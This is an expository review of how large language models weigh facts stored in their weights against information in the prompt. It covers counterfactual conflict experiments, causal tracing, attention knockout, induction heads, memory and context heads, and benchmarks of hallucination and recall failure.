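# Factual Recall and In-Context Consistency in Large Language Models

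## The two sources of a model's answer

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. Given a passage, it assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. A program picks one of the likely tokens, adds it to the passage and runs the network again. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude produce their answers this way, and those answers depend on both stored knowledge and context. Stored knowledge, which papers call parametric knowledge, is what a model can produce from its weights alone. The weights are the billions of numbers that training adjusts. The context is all the text available to the model when it answers, including instructions, documents, the user's messages and the model's earlier replies.

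A model's weights and its context can conflict, partly because the weights stay fixed after training while the world changes. *Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) gives the example of men's football. A model whose training ended before the 2026 World Cup final has Argentina stored in its weights as champions, and a user can correct this by stating in the prompt that Spain won. The model should follow the context in that case, but not when an attacker has planted a falsehood in it.

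### Why text prediction teaches both

During pretraining, the network predicts the next token at each position in a very large body of text. The loss for each prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the token that actually follows. The training procedure then slightly adjusts every weight in the direction that would have made the loss smaller. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, describes most other methods in modern AI as ways of harnessing what this process produces.

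Learning facts lowers a model's training loss, even though the objective is only to predict text. If a biography opens with "Marie Curie was born in", the preceding text does not contain the city, so the model can give "Warsaw" a high probability only if the fact is stored in its weights. When the biography mentions her birthplace again some paragraphs later, the model can copy the city from the earlier text. Copying also works for information the model could not have learned in training, such as the name of a character in a new novel, and it works whether or not the copied statement is true. In a story where London is the capital of Poland, the best prediction for the Polish capital is London.

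Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested this account in *How Training Data Shapes the Use of Parametric and In-Context Knowledge* by training a small eight-layer model from scratch on biographies of 50,000 invented people. In one version of the corpus, each document gave a person's details once. In another, each document held two differently worded paragraphs about each of three people, in shuffled order. The model trained on the first version could recall the details but could not use a paragraph about somebody new. The model trained on the second could do both, and it learned to use the context earlier in training than it learned to recall. Kim and colleagues suggest that context use came first because the model can apply one general copying routine to every document, whereas it has to learn each person's details separately.

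Templated biographies are far more uniform than real prose, but the same order of events appeared in Pythia, a family of open models whose developers released checkpoints from throughout training. In ordinary text, items also come in bursts and a great many are rare, and *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2022) identifies both features as drivers of in-context learning.

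### Inside a transformer

Almost all of today's large language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of blocks. Each block contains attention heads and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) layer, which many papers call a feed-forward layer. An attention head gives each earlier position in the text a weight and brings a weighted mix of their information to the current position. An MLP layer processes each position separately, and researchers think these layers hold much of a model's factual associations. *Memory in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes attention as reading the context and the MLP layers as storing what the model learns in training, but notes exceptions to this division.

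Heads and MLP layers add their outputs to the vector at a position, and the running total is called the residual stream. Researchers with access to the model can therefore separate the total into its parts. At the last position, the final vector x is the token's starting vector plus the output of every head and MLP layer. A matrix called the unembedding holds one vector u for each token in the vocabulary, and the dot product u·x is that token's raw score, or logit. The softmax function converts logits into probabilities by dividing each token's exp(logit) by the sum of exp(logit) over the whole vocabulary. Apart from a rescaling step just before the unembedding, each component therefore contributes separately to the scores of "Warsaw" and "London".

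A model normally applies the unembedding only to the final vector. The logit lens applies it to the residual stream after each block to show what the model would predict if it stopped there. Fouilhé and colleagues use the lens to track the gap log P(London) − log P(Warsaw) from block to block. However, the unembedding is suited to the last layer, and an intermediate layer may hold an answer in a form that the unembedding cannot decode. The model may therefore have already retrieved one or both cities even if the gap is flat in the early blocks.

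### Setting the sources against each other

The standard test comes from Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023), in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*. They gave models the prompt "The capital of Poland is London. Q: What is the capital of Poland? A:" and similar prompts that pair each country with the wrong capitals, 62,992 in all. Warsaw is the memorized answer, the one the weights favour, and London is the context answer, which the papers call the in-context answer. For a single prompt the definitions are

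P(memorized) = P(Warsaw | prompt)

P(in-context) = P(London | prompt)

where the bar means "given". The two need not add up to 1. A model might put 0.6 on Warsaw and 0.3 on London and spread the remaining 0.1 over other continuations. Researchers use the same names for the share of prompts on which each answer wins. To find the winner, they either let the model write a few words and search them for the two cities, or compare the probabilities of the cities directly.

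The prompt deliberately includes a false statement because we can distinguish recall from copying only when they lead to different answers. If the prompt had begun with "The capital of Poland is Warsaw", a model would have answered Warsaw whether it recalled the fact or copied the sentence.

A conflict between the prompt and a fact shows which source a model favours only if the weights hold that fact. When a model answers London, the prompt may have overridden a stored answer of Warsaw, or the model may have had no stored answer. Fouilhé and colleagues therefore also ran each question without the false statement. On book authors, GPT-2 and all the Pythia models up to 2.8 billion parameters recalled nothing, so when they followed the prompt, they had no stored answer to override.

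In tests with real documents, this check is part of selecting the questions. *Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents* (2024) first collects each model's closed-book answers, given with no document in the prompt. It then keeps only the questions where the document contradicts the model's answer, so each model has its own test set. Of the 12,836 questions in the NQ collection, this kept 54% for Llama2-7B and 39% for the stronger Mixtral-8x7B. In these sets, the document is usually right and the closed-book answer wrong, the reverse of the Poland prompt. The closed-book answer, though treated as the model's "memory", may be little more than a guess.

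### Senses of consistency and kinds of conflict

In-context consistency is agreement of an answer with the context, whether or not the answer is true. The phrase covers three different things:

- Agreement with statements in the prompt: the prompt gives London as the capital of Poland, and the model answers London.
- Agreement with the model's own earlier turns: the model has already answered Warsaw, and it answers Warsaw again after the user objects.
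- Fit with the role the conversation has set up: the user asks for the voice of a fourteenth-century Polish courtier, and the model answers Kraków.

The two sources of a model's answer can conflict, and an experiment has to be clear about which one it measures. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) uses two prompt designs that differ on this point. The first puts a false sentence before the question. The second is a short conversation in which the model's own closed-book answer appears in its earlier turn, and the user then says that a new source disagrees. Claude Sonnet 4.6 went along with the false sentence 99.1% of the time in the one-message design and 85.1% of the time in the conversation.

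Jeripity Venkata attributes the drop to stored knowledge that the earlier answer activated. But that answer is also text in the context, so a model can stay consistent with it by copying. Placing a wrong answer in the earlier turn would distinguish these explanations, since recall and self-consistency would then favour different answers.

Xu, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Conflicts for LLMs*, sort conflicts by where the conflicting information comes from. In a context-memory conflict, the context contradicts the model's stored knowledge, as with Poland and London. They name outdated training data and misinformation as the main causes. An inter-context conflict is between parts of the context, such as two web pages fetched by a search tool. An intra-memory conflict is within the weights, and it shows when rewording a question changes the model's answer. Xu and colleagues trace it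 to contradictions in the training data.

Their definition of context includes the dialogue history, so a clash between a model's earlier reply and a user's new claim is an inter-context conflict, and often also a context-memory conflict. Intra-memory conflict is the hardest kind to study because experimenters can't control what the weights contain as easily as they can control what a prompt contains. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) counts only two notable earlier studies of it.

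### Three hypotheses

A model may answer mainly from recall. If so, P(memorized) should stay high for every fact stored in the weights, whatever sentence comes before the question, and the context should matter only for facts the weights don't store. Alternatively, the model may answer mainly from the context. P(in-context) should then be high for famous and obscure countries alike, and stored knowledge should decide the answer only when the context doesn't supply one.

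The remaining hypothesis is that both processes run on every question and compete. If so, the model's answer should depend on how often the training text mentioned the country, how the question is worded, and how much text supports the false claim. Both cities should also be detectable inside the model, and weakening the components that promote one city should make the other a more likely answer.

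Chan, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning*, put competition into a formula. Their simplified model predicts a label for a query x that follows a number of labelled examples:

f = α·g + (1 − α)·h

The predictor g depends only on the query and stores a separate memorized entry for each query. The predictor h depends only on the labels in the context and outputs a weighted average of them, which is a simplified form of copying. The gate α lies between 0 and 1 and can vary by input. Setting α to 1 for every input gives pure recall, and setting it to 0 for every input gives pure context tracking.

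Chan and colleagues then compare the errors of the two predictors. The avoidable error of g can shrink about as fast as log(N)/N, where N is the number of times the query appeared in training. The error of h does not depend on N, and it cannot fall below a certain level if some of the labels in the context are irrelevant. Predicting from the context is therefore more accurate for rare items, but predicting from memory eventually becomes more accurate as items become more common. A gate that always picks the more accurate predictor would produce the same dependence on frequency that Yu and colleagues reported for capitals.

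This derivation is about a classifier with the gate built in, and nobody has found a single component in a language model that acts as α. The evidence that one network can hold both processes is more direct. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026) follows a two-layer transformer without MLP layers through training and finds that learning concentrates on four directions in the weights. Three together implement copying from the context, the fourth implements a memorized association, and the two circuits compete during training. This does not show that they compete over a particular answer, because a network could learn both circuits and still use only one of them on any given question.

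### What post-training adds

Developers post-train chat models by tuning the pretrained network on example conversations and human preferences. This teaches the model to treat the context as a conversation between a user who makes requests and an assistant that fulfils them. It also changes how much the model relies on memory and how much on the context. When Kim and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia-6.9B on a set of instructions and responses, the share of conflicts between the two sources in which the model gave the memorized answer fell from 87% to 18%. Such short training is more likely to have changed the priority of the facts than to have erased them. Post-training can also increase reliance on memory. Fouilhé and colleagues found that it did so in the Ministral-3 Instruct models, while the Qwen3 models came to rely on memory less.

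Post-trained models also respond to explicit instructions about which source to use. When Jeripity Venkata told five of them to answer only from a document containing a false statement, they followed the statement almost every time. When told to use their own knowledge, they still followed it 6% to 71% of the time, depending on the model.

### What each kind of experiment can show

Probing examines a model without changing its weights or prompt. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on the model's internal vectors, or hidden states, to read off some property, such as whether a statement is true. *LUMOS* (2026) helps interpret such results by separating four stages: exposure to a fact in the training data, the hidden states, the probabilities over possible answers, and the final output. Information can be present at one stage and have no effect at the next. A successful probe shows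 that the hidden states contain the information, but not whether the model uses it to answer.

Knowledge editing changes a model's weights but keeps the prompt the same. If the answer changes, the edited weights causally affect it, which a probe cannot establish. This does not show that the original fact was stored where the edit was made. Augenstein (2026), in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, points to ripple effects of editing on facts that nobody meant to change, and to the loss of rarely mentioned facts.

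Retrieval experiments keep the model's weights fixed and change the context. They compare closed-book answers with answers under retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a system fetches documents and places them in the context before the model answers. Of the three methods, this is the closest to how people use these systems, provided that the documents are realistic. Augenstein's group paired claims with real web evidence and found that retrieved evidence rarely conflicted outright with stored knowledge, and that artificial test sets had exaggerated how often models reject the context. A result on the Poland prompt therefore measures the relative strength of the two sources when they conflict, but gives little information about how often they conflict.

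## How a stored fact is recalled from the weights

Researchers can study recall on its own when the context does not supply the answer, because the model then has to recall it. The usual test is an unfinished sentence, such as "Beats Music is owned by", which the model should continue with "Apple". The papers divide such a fact into a subject (Beats Music), a relation (ownership) and an attribute (Apple). The subject and the relation appear at different positions in the text, but the model has to predict the attribute at the last position. Recall therefore requires both stored associations and a way to move the right one to the last position.

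### MLP layers as key-value memories

Mor Geva and three co-authors proposed in 2021, in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, that the MLP layers are the store. An MLP layer multiplies its input by one matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function σ, and multiplies the result by another matrix. If h is the vector that enters the layer, the output is a sum over the layer's hidden units:

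m = σ(k₁·h)·v₁ + σ(k₂·h)·v₂ + … + σ(kₙ·h)·vₙ

Each unit has a key k, taken from the first matrix, and a value v, taken from the second. The dot product k·h measures how well the input matches the key, and the better the match, the more of the value the layer adds to the residual stream. For example, a key that matches "Beats Music" could be paired with a value that raises the score of "Apple". In practice, a fact rarely has its own unit. *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (2026) explains that models represent far more features than they have neurons and spread each feature over many neurons.

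*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) contrasts this with the traditional view of a deep network as a cascade that assembles simple features into complex ones. An MLP layer can combine features this way, but it can also add information that the input did not contain.

The nonlinear function matters because an attribute depends on a pair. Ownership and headquarters lead to different answers for the same company. If s and r are the vectors for the subject and the relation, a purely linear layer would respond to s + r with the sum of its separate responses to each, and could not single out the combination. *Fine-Tuning Dynamics of In-Context Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) uses squaring as its nonlinear function. A unit with key k then produces

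(k·(s + r))² = (k·s)² + 2(k·s)(k·r) + (k·r)²

and the middle term is large only when the key matches both the subject and the relation. In that paper an MLP layer stores a fact if, given the sum of the two vectors, its output points more towards the right attribute than towards any other token. The MLP layers of pretrained models behaved similarly on the paper's recall task, which is some evidence that the construction isn't just a mathematical convenience.

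### Causal tracing

The key-value account describes what an MLP layer could store, but not which layers matter for a given prompt. Kevin Meng and colleagues developed causal tracing in 2022 to find out. The method runs the same prompt through the model three times:

1. In the clean run, the model reads "Beats Music is owned by", and the experimenters record the internal vectors at every position and layer.
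2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the input vectors of the subject's tokens. The model can no longer tell which company the sentence is about, and the probability of "Apple" falls.
3. In the restored run, they add the same noise but overwrite one internal vector with its clean value, and let the model compute everything after it as usual.

The effect of that vector is P(Apple | restored run) − P(Apple | corrupted run). Repeating the third run for each position and layer maps where a clean vector brings the answer back. Meng and colleagues found that the effects were concentrated at the last token of the subject, in the middle MLP layers, and used this to choose where their editing method, ROME, would change the weights.

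The map shows which vectors carry enough information to restore the answer, but not where the model got that information. Restoring a vector in layer 15 may bring back "Apple" because layer 15 supplied the association, or because layer 5 had already supplied it and the vector carried it along. The method also doesn't show how the information travels from the subject to the end of the sentence.

### From subject to attribute

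In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) traced how GPT-2 (48 layers) and GPT-J (28 layers) recall facts. For each model, they used about 1,200 prompts that it completed correctly. Their main tool was attention knockout. Since only attention moves information between positions, they blocked the last position from attending to chosen earlier tokens over a window of a few layers, then measured how much the probability of the correct attribute fell.

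Blocking the subject's tokens in the middle and upper layers cut the probability by up to 60%. Blocking the other tokens, which express the relation, cut it by 35–45%, and this drop came from earlier layers. Information about the relation therefore reaches the last position before information about the subject, even when the two appeared in a different order in the sentence.

For "Beats Music is owned by", the account that Geva and colleagues give has three steps.

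**Enrichment.** At the last token of "Beats Music", the early MLP layers add information about many things associated with the company to the token's vector. The model can't yet select one, because the vector depends only on the text up to that point and "is owned by" comes afterwards. When the researchers applied the logit lens to GPT-2's vector for "Iron Man", the tokens "Marvel", "armor", "Tony" and "Stark" scored highly. The share of the 50 top-scoring tokens that also appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject rose through the layers to nearly 50%. Switching off ten consecutive early MLP layers at this position reduced that share by about 88%, whereas switching off attention reduced it by less than 30%.

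**Arrival of the relation.** Attention carries information about the relation from the tokens "is owned by" to the last position. The vectors at these tokens need little processing beforehand. The researchers found that replacing them with versions from much earlier layers disrupted later steps less than replacing the subject's vectors in the same way.

**Extraction.** In the upper layers, attention heads at the last position read from the enriched subject and write the attribute into the residual stream. In 68.2% of GPT-2's prompts, the output of at least one attention layer had the final answer as its top-scoring token, compared with 31.3% for MLP layers. The answer ranked about 1,000th on average in the subject's own vector, so the heads were not simply passing on a word that already stood out there. When the last position could not attend to the subject, the share for attention layers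 fell to 30.2%.

Attention heads also store some factual knowledge. Geva and colleagues examined the matrices that determine what a head outputs when it attends to a given token. In 30.2% of the extractions in GPT-2, at least one head had the answer among its ten strongest outputs for one of the subject's tokens. About 150 heads held such pairings of subject tokens and answers, with up to hundreds in a single head. Recalling a fact such as who owns Beats Music can therefore depend on both early MLP layers and late attention heads, so the common description of MLP layers as storing facts and attention as reading them oversimplifies the process.

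The logit lens is less reliable in early layers, and information can bypass a blocked connection through other positions. The researchers blocked a window of layers partly to limit this. The account also covers only successful recall, in models that are small and old by current standards.

### How general the picture is

*Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) repeated the tracing on more model families. In GPT-2 XL and Llama-3.2-1B the effects again concentrated in the early MLP layers, but in models based on Qwen the early attention layers mattered more. The model appears to gather facts about a multi-token name at its last token, but when the name is a single token, more of the effect moves to the token just after it. Early processing at or near the subject looks like a general feature of recall, but the type of layer with the largest effect varies between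 models.

Theory suggests why the place where a fact is kept can vary. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) constructs a model in which each subject's input vector already contains all its answers, one block per relation. With N subjects and R relations, the vector needs 6R·log(N) + 1 numbers, so its length grows in proportion to the number of relations but very slowly with the number of subjects. Either an MLP layer or a set of attention heads can then pick out the right block. *Understanding Contextual Recall in Transformers* (2026) shows that a one-layer model with no MLP layer can recall facts perfectly. One of its heads attends to the subject and filters out attributes that belong to other subjects. Both results are existence proofs for small, simplified sets of facts. They show that the transformer architecture doesn't determine where a fact is kept, so how a trained model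 divides recall between MLP layers and attention heads has to be found by experiment.

### Recognizing a name without recalling the fact

Nothing in the three steps determines when to stop, so they will produce a plausible owner even for a made-up company unless another mechanism intervenes. Part of that mechanism is a signal for whether the model recognizes the name.

*Do I Know This Entity?* (2024) used sparse autoencoders to find a signal in Google's Gemma models that indicates whether the model can recall facts about an entity. A sparse autoencoder is an auxiliary network that rewrites an internal vector as a sum of a few directions from a very large set, with each direction intended to represent one recognizable property. At the last token of a name, some directions were active almost exclusively for entities the model could recall facts about, and others almost exclusively for unknown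 entities. Strengthening the "known" direction during a question about an invented athlete made the model more likely to make up an answer, so the direction affects whether the model answers even when it has no facts to recall.

Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) describes a fuller circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Features that lead the model to decline a question are active by default, and features for known entities suppress them. The model answers a question about Michael Jordan's sport because his name is familiar, but when the name is invented, the suppression is weak and the model declines to answer. The circuit can fail when the name is familiar but the requested fact isn't, because recognizing the name is enough to suppress the refusal. In terms of the steps above, the enriched subject representation may contain many attributes but lack the requested one.

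How often this ends in a guess differs greatly between current models. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced a test of 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics for the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. At its launch, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025), all but three models were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one. The current version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, defines the "hallucination rate" as

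incorrect ÷ (incorrect + partial + not attempted)

This is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model didn't get right, which is in effect how often it guesses when it doesn't know. The figures below come from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) for October and *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) for November.

| Model and effort setting | Reported | Guessing rate |
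|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (max) | 17 November 2026 | 59% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (max) | 17 November 2026 | 55% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | 28 October 2026 | 50% |
| GPT-6 Astra (max) | 28 October 2026 | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 28 October 2026 | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 28 October 2026 | 4% |

The guessing rate doesn't show how often a model needs to guess. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, 79%, and a net score (right answers minus wrong ones) of 67, so it is wrong on about 12% of all questions and has a guessing rate of roughly 57%. Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort has an accuracy of 58% and a net score of 54, so it is wrong on only about 4% of all questions. Fable therefore gives more right answers than Carbon, but also more wrong ones.

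Guessing is also fairly independent of how much a model knows. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has one of the lowest rates on the leaderboard, at 8%. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that the rate at maximum effort fell from 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for its successor, GPT-6 Astra. Accuracy rose only modestly, so the large drop suggests a change in when the model declines to answer.

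### Encoding and recall

A wrong answer on such a test doesn't show that the weights lack the fact. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tried to separate facts a model never stored from facts it stored but can't retrieve. Their benchmark, WikiProfile, has 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, each with ten questions. An automated pipeline wrote the questions and checked them against web search before the researchers validated them by hand. They collected over 4 million answers from 13 models, run with and without thinking. The newest of these models, GPT-5.2 and the Gemini 3 family, are a generation behind those in the table above.

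One of their examples is that Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club. A direct question follows the order of the source text and asks where Oasis first played. A reverse question asks which band first played at the Boardwalk. The model answers each question q eight times, and its grade is

g(q) = correct ÷ (correct + incorrect)

A fact counts as encoded if g(q) is above 0.5 for at least one of two prompts that resemble the training text. One prompt gives the original Wikipedia passage up to just before the answer, for the model to complete. The other gives the same passage but ends with a direct question. Neither contains the answer, and the model is not allowed to think first, because it could then work out the answer. A fact counts as known if g(q) is above 0.5 for all four of the plain questions, two direct and two reverse, with the two in each pair worded differently. Combining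 the two tests gives five profiles.

| Profile | Encoded | Known without thinking | Known with thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct recall | yes | yes | not required |
| Recall with thinking | yes | no | yes |
| Recall failure | yes | no | no |
| Inference without encoding | no | no | yes |
| Encoding failure | no | no | no |

By this measure the frontier models encoded 95–98% of the facts, yet failed to recall 25–33% of them without thinking. Even with thinking, they failed to recall 11–12%. Among Google's open Gemma 3 models, encoding failures fell from 85% at 1 billion parameters to 23% at 27 billion, but the larger model failed to recall many of the newly encoded facts.

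Recall failures were most common for obscure subjects. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 99.5% of the facts from the most visited fifth of the Wikipedia pages and 94.5% of those from the least visited fifth. Of the encoded facts, it recalled 84.6% of the popular ones and 63.3% of the rare ones. Earlier researchers had mostly attributed errors on rare facts to limits on what a model can store.

### The reversal curse

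Recall also depended on the direction of the question. Without thinking, GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of encoded facts on direct questions and 74% on reverse ones. Lukas Berglund and colleagues had named this effect the "reversal curse", in which a model trained on "A is B" often can't answer a question that starts from B. The steps of recall suggest why. If the MLP layers attach the Boardwalk to "Oasis" when the model reads the band's name, the model would still need a separate association, with a different key, to recall Oasis when it reads "the Boardwalk".

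Calderon and colleagues think the association is stored in both directions but models have trouble accessing it in reverse, because the disadvantage vanished in multiple-choice form. Reverse questions were easier than direct ones for nine of the 13 models and about equally hard for the other four. But a multiple-choice question puts the word "Oasis" in the context, so the model can enrich each candidate in the usual forward direction and pick the band whose associations include the Boardwalk. The experiment therefore doesn't settle whether the association is stored in one direction or both.

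### Why context and thinking help recall

In either case, the result shows how much recall depends on the context, even when the context doesn't state the answer. A model that fails to name the club when asked a bare question can recall it from its weights when given a Wikipedia passage about the early days of Oasis. This complicates the closed-book checks that conflict experiments rely on, because a model that fails the bare question may still encode the fact, and a document in the prompt could help the model recall it, whatever the document claims.

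Thinking seems to work in a similar way. In models trained to think, it recovered 40–65% of the facts that were encoded but not directly known, compared with 5–20% of those that weren't encoded. The gains were largest where direct recall was weakest. Gemini 3 Pro gained 20.1 percentage points on rare facts and 11.3 on popular ones, while GPT-5 gained 19 points on reverse questions and 12 on direct ones. These questions need no chain of deductions, so Calderon and colleagues conclude that thinking mainly helps a model find what it has stored. They ruled out lucky hits from more varied answers, because thinking made the models more consistent. A concurrent study by Zorik Gekhman and colleagues attributes part of the benefit to priming, in which the model adds related facts to its own context that make the wanted one easier to produce.

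Some of the benefit could still come from inference. A model that has encoded a fact has probably also encoded related facts, which give it more to reason from.

### What the encoding test can miss

The behavioural definition works even on closed models, whose weights outsiders can't inspect. Its main weakness is that it sets unequal thresholds: a fact counts as encoded after one success in two attempts, but as known only after four successes in four. Suppose a model passed every kind of prompt 90% of the time, independently, with no special difficulty in recall. Then 1 − 0.1² = 99% of facts would count as encoded and 0.9⁴ = 66% as known, which is close to the reported pattern. At an 80% pass rate, the figures would be 96% and 41%. A modest difference in difficulty between popular and rare facts could therefore also produce a small encoding gap and a large recall gap.

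In practice, answers to similar questions are far from independent, which shrinks the effect, and Calderon and colleagues found that their conclusions held at other thresholds. GPT-5 also recalls only 82.9% of its encoded facts on direct questions, so it misses about a sixth even in the easier direction. The gap is probably real, but the 25–33% figure depends partly on how strictly the paper defines knowing. A fairer measure would compare answers to the same direct question with and without the Wikipedia passage before it.

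The test can also misclassify individual facts. A passage of about a hundred words may narrow the options enough for the model to guess correctly, even though the pipeline tried to exclude guessable answers, and the fact then counts as encoded when it isn't. A fact that the model recalls with neither prompt counts as missing even if the weights hold it. Because the benchmark draws only on Wikipedia, which developers tend to favour in training, the 95–98% figure may not hold for a company's internal documents or a little-used programming library.

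The test also cannot identify which step of recall fails. The attribute may never reach the subject's vector, or the attention heads may fail to extract it from there. Calderon and colleagues couldn't examine the internals of the frontier models, and Geva and colleagues traced only prompts that their models answered correctly.

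## How attention heads copy from the context and compete with recall

When the context already contains an answer, a model can copy it if an attention head finds the answer and moves it to the last position. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes the simplest heads that do this, called induction heads. If token B followed token A earlier in the text and A has just appeared again, an induction head makes the model more likely to predict B next.

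### Copying on a short sequence

Suppose a model reads a list that pairs countries with cities, and each word is one token:

Poland London ; Poland

The model now has to predict the fifth token. An induction head can help with this prediction only if another head in an earlier layer has already computed the information it uses.

1. In the earlier layer, a previous-token head at each position copies information from the position just before it. The vector at "London" now records that "Poland" came immediately before.
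2. In the later layer, the induction head at the last position compares a query vector, which here encodes "Poland", with a key vector from each earlier position. The key at "London" encodes the record from step 1, so it matches best and gets most of the attention.
3. The induction head reads the token at that position and adds a vector to the residual stream that raises the logit of "London".

The mechanism needs at least two layers because the second head depends on the first. Olsson and colleagues found induction heads in two-layer models but not in one-layer models. The rule works for any A and B, so it doesn't depend on stored facts about Poland or London.

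To identify these heads, Olsson and colleagues ran a model on a repeated sequence of random tokens, so it had nothing to recall. A head counts as an induction head if it attends to the token that followed the current token's previous occurrence and raises that token's logit. They found causal evidence that induction heads drive learning from context in small models, but mostly correlations for large ones. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) added a causal test on somewhat larger models. When all induction heads were switched off, models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters predicted synthetic sequences no better than chance, and a model with 3 billion did much worse. Switching off the same number of other heads made little difference.

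Real questions rarely repeat the context word for word. In the prompt "The capital of Poland is London. Q: What is the capital of Poland? A:", London comes after "is", but the model has to answer after "A:", where a literal match finds nothing. Olsson and colleagues suggest that some heads match tokens that are similar but not identical. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) found heads that copy whole words and names by meaning and also help with translation. When they disabled the heads that copy token by token, models paraphrased text they would otherwise have repeated exactly. For long documents, *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality* (2024) identifies a small set of "retrieval heads". These heads form during pretraining, and later versions of the same model reuse them.

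### Two answers in one sum

A copied answer and a recalled answer meet in the residual stream at the last position. There, one head can add to the logit of London while another adds to that of Warsaw. The numbers in this example are invented:

| Contribution at the last position | Warsaw | London |
|---|---|---|
| Copying head, reading "London" | 0.0 | +3.0 |
| Recall head, reading "Poland" | +2.0 | 0.0 |
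| Everything else | +1.0 | +1.0 |
| Total logit | 3.0 | 4.0 |

The softmax makes London exp(4.0 − 3.0) ≈ 2.7 times as likely as Warsaw. If a third head attends to "London" and lowers that token's logit by 1.5, London's logit falls to 2.5 while Warsaw's stays at 3.0. Warsaw is then exp(0.5) ≈ 1.6 times as likely as London. A memorized answer can therefore win without stronger recall.

The sum describes a single run of the model. Changing one head changes the input to every later component and may change what those components contribute, so the new total is hard to predict from the old table.

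### Scaling a single head

Yu and colleagues used this sum to look for the heads that most affect which answer the model gives. They took 200 prompts, half of which Pythia-1.4B had answered from memory and half from the context, and computed how much more each of the model's 384 heads contributed to the memorized answer than to the context answer. Some heads consistently contributed more to one of the two. They picked a "memory head" in layer 15 and an "in-context head" in layer 19, and multiplied the output of each by a constant.

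The best constant for the memory head was −0.7. In the worked sum, this would change the recall head's contribution to Warsaw from +2.0 to −1.4, so the head would lower Warsaw's score rather than just stop raising it. Across the full set of capital prompts, the share of context answers rose from 26% to 86.2% and the share of memorized answers fell from 43% to 4%, as the competition hypothesis predicts.

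The opposite change was much harder to produce. Strengthening the memory head raised the share of memorized answers only from 43% to 50%. Yu and colleagues suggest that changing attention alone may not be enough, because MLP layers also supply facts.

The memory head seems to specialize in places rather than in facts generally. When the researchers decomposed its weights, the tokens it promoted most strongly were largely geographical. They then applied the same scaling to CounterFact, a dataset that covers many kinds of fact, and both memorized and context answers became less common while invalid ones increased.

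### Winning by suppression

*Competition of Mechanisms* (Ortu, Jin and colleagues, 2024) tested a wider range of facts with 10,000 prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". GPT-2 small favoured the context answer (here, Google) over the factual one (Apple) on 96% of them. At the last position, attention layers contributed more than MLP layers to the gap between the two answers, and a few heads in the later layers accounted for most of it.

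Like the third head in the worked sum, the two heads that most favoured the true answer attended to "Google", as the copying heads did, but lowered its logit. When Ortu and colleagues multiplied these two heads' attention to the false company by five, the share of memorized answers rose from 4% to 50%. This changed only two of the model's 33,264 attention values. In Pythia-6.9B, changing three values raised the share from 30% to 50%.

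MLP layers may still affect the outcome in other settings. Jeripity Venkata cites work in which copying heads fail to retain the context and MLP layers overwrite it with stored knowledge.

Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiments in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*. GPT-2 small could recall only 5,179 of the 10,000 facts in its dataset, which was meant to contain only facts it could recall. After they corrected this, the main results held for both original models. In the newer Llama 3.1 8B, they found one head that strongly favoured the context answer, but the heads favouring the memorized answer were not similarly concentrated. Changing the most influential heads raised the share of memorized answers only from 15% to 22%. The model may spread recall over more heads, or the logit lens may have missed the important ones.

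The wording of the prompt mattered as much as the heads. The original prompt repeats a sentence almost exactly, which is ideal for an induction head. When Dotsinski and colleagues replaced the repeated sentence with a question ("What company developed iPhone?"), GPT-2 small gave the memorized answer about half the time without any intervention, up from 5% with the original prompt. When they combined the question with the change to the two heads, the model almost never answered Google, but on more than 1,300 of the 4,329 prompts it gave neither company. Suppressing the copied answer can let the model give the memorized one, but doesn't ensure that it will.

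Some of the apparent recall in this dataset may also be copying. More than half of the prompts concern vehicles or electronics, and many of the product names contain the maker's name, as in "Honda Aviator". A model can copy "Honda" from the subject without recalling it from its weights. The intervention on the two heads made memorized answers the majority in only three subject areas, including vehicles and electronics.

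### Memory heads and context heads

Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, drew the sharpest distinction between heads that recall and heads that copy. They traced how GPT-2 XL and GPT-J process prompts that state a false capital, and found the same early steps as in ordinary recall. In the later layers, "memory heads" extract the capital the model learned in training, while "context heads" copy the one given in the prompt. They proposed that the two kinds of head may be mutually exclusive when the prompt conflicts with what the model learned.

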